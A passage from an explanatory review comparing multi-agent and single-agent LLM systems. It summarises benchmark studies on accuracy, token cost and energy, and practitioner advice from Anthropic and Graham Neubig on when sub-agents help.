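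With so little reasoning per trial, most runs were probably too short for a crowded context to hurt the single agent. The study is therefore good evidence about how well different tasks can be divided, but weaker evidence about long research jobs. Its results are also less precise for software than for the other tasks, because each combination on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench covered only 20 tasks.

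On BrowseComp-Plus, systems with a weak planner and strong sub-agents did better than those with a strong planner and weak sub-agents in all three model families.

### Six designs on the same model

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six published multi-agent designs in one harness, with the same tools, scoring and model (GPT-4.1, from 2025). They ran each design three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks covering maths, reading, programming and following instructions. They also ran the designs on GAIA, the test of web research and file handling, once with GPT-4.1 and once with Qwen3-32B.

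| Design | Ten benchmarks | Tokens, relative to the single agent | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% | 25.5% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% | 18.8% |

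Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, and about two-thirds of its lead came from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. The other multi-agent systems scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also used far fewer tokens than the single agent, so their low scores don't show how well they could do with as many tokens.

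Jarvis is the closest of the six to a planner with sub-agents, because it follows HuggingGPT's design. It did badly on the short problems, which offer little to delegate. On GAIA with GPT-4.1, it answered 77 of 165 questions correctly, against 62 for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, it did worse than the single agent. The benefit of a planner evidently depends on the model as well as the task, although each GAIA figure comes from one run.

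More discussion between agents can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one ChatEval run on school maths problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one in 371 cases. The system changed 36 answers from correct to wrong and only 6 from wrong to correct.

A supplementary test shows why the harness has to stay the same in these comparisons. Claude Code, running GPT-4.1 and creating its own sub-agents, answered 66.7% of the GAIA questions using about 53,000 tokens per question, while Jarvis used over 330,000. Both are multi-agent systems with the same model, but the difference between them is more than twice the gap between Jarvis and the single agent.

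### Larger programming jobs

In newer experiments on building whole programs, delegation brought small gains. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build complete programs from specifications, and compared a single agent to a planner with parallel sub-agents at equal time and at equal cost. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

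The gain from delegation was larger on hard tasks, but much of it didn't require sub-agents. On tasks that came with a working reference program, Zhang got most of the gain at a fraction of the cost by adding one sentence telling a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to examine that program first. Sub-agents helped less with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work more. In long runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its history, so a fresh context can help without a second agent. Sub-agents did produce more modular code, with more files and shorter functions.

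Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes a similar test in which agents built web applications. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Teams*, gives the scores for 50 applications, with up to five sub-agents in each team:

| Model and reasoning effort | Tests passed alone | Tests passed as a team | Cost of the team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 |
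| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol gained more from working alone at maximum effort than from working in a team at medium effort, so Vals AI suggests considering higher effort as an alternative to a team. Each configuration ran only once, and the two models used different harnesses.

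For smaller software jobs, extra agents are even harder to justify. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Song, 2026) tested six open models on five tasks, including writing code and reading system logs. On average, multi-agent designs used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query to a model and took about six times as long. Of the 66 configurations that no other configuration beat on every measure, 59 used one agent or none. Extra agents did improve average accuracy at finding security flaws.

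### What practitioners advise

*Building multi-agent systems* estimates, based on Anthropic's own testing, that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic hasn't published the tasks or the measurements. The range is plausible even though delegation usually cost one and a half to three times as much in MS-Eval, because caching lets token counts rise faster than cost.

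The same guide warns that parallel agents often take longer than a single agent because they do much more work in total, and it recommends them mainly for thoroughness. The warning fits MS-Eval's results, in which none of the practical designs saved critical steps with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Anthropic also advises dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by type of work. An agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too, because the reasons for its choices are already in its context. In one of the company's experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic does recommend a separate tester when it only has to run the finished product, because that requires little background. This resembles Cognition's arrangement of one writer with separate reviewers.

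In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* went further and advised companies to fold many of their sub-agents back into one. Some companies give each department its own sub-agent, so the system copies the organisation chart. One customer had about a dozen specialist sub-agents behind a single customer-facing service, and found that they made it slower and its tone inconsistent. Anthropic suggests a single agent that loads skills, the written guidance for a particular kind of task, only when it needs them, which gives it specialist knowledge without a handover. Anthropic would still use sub-agents in much the same three cases as before: when a crowded context measurably hurts a single agent's performance, when parallel work needs fresh contexts, and when a single agent has trouble choosing tools or following conflicting instructions.

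Anthropic says that single agents with skills often gave better results than sub-agents in comparisons at several companies, and often cost less and responded faster. It gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences were or whether the budgets were equal. Specialised sub-agents did best in MS-Eval, but this doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice, because Ding and colleagues didn't test the single agent with skills that Anthropic recommends. They compared the specialised sub-agents with other sub-agents and with a plain single agent, and they switched off Kimi Code's built-in skills.

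Graham Neubig made a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, based on experience with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current models. He describes a team with separate agents for reproducing a fault, locating it, editing the code and checking the repair. The checker can't search for other affected files, because only the locator has the search tool. Each handover can also lose information, and developers have several sets of prompts to maintain. OpenHands instead gave one agent general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and combined the separate prompts into one.

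Neubig gives no measurements and acknowledges that a long combined prompt can distract a model. In software repair, later tests support Neubig's argument for using a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent on this work.

Neubig still sees a use for several agents when one has access to private information or when they act for different people. The reason for separating them then has little to do with performance. A buyer and a seller negotiating through agents would each want their own, even if a single agent could settle the price faster.
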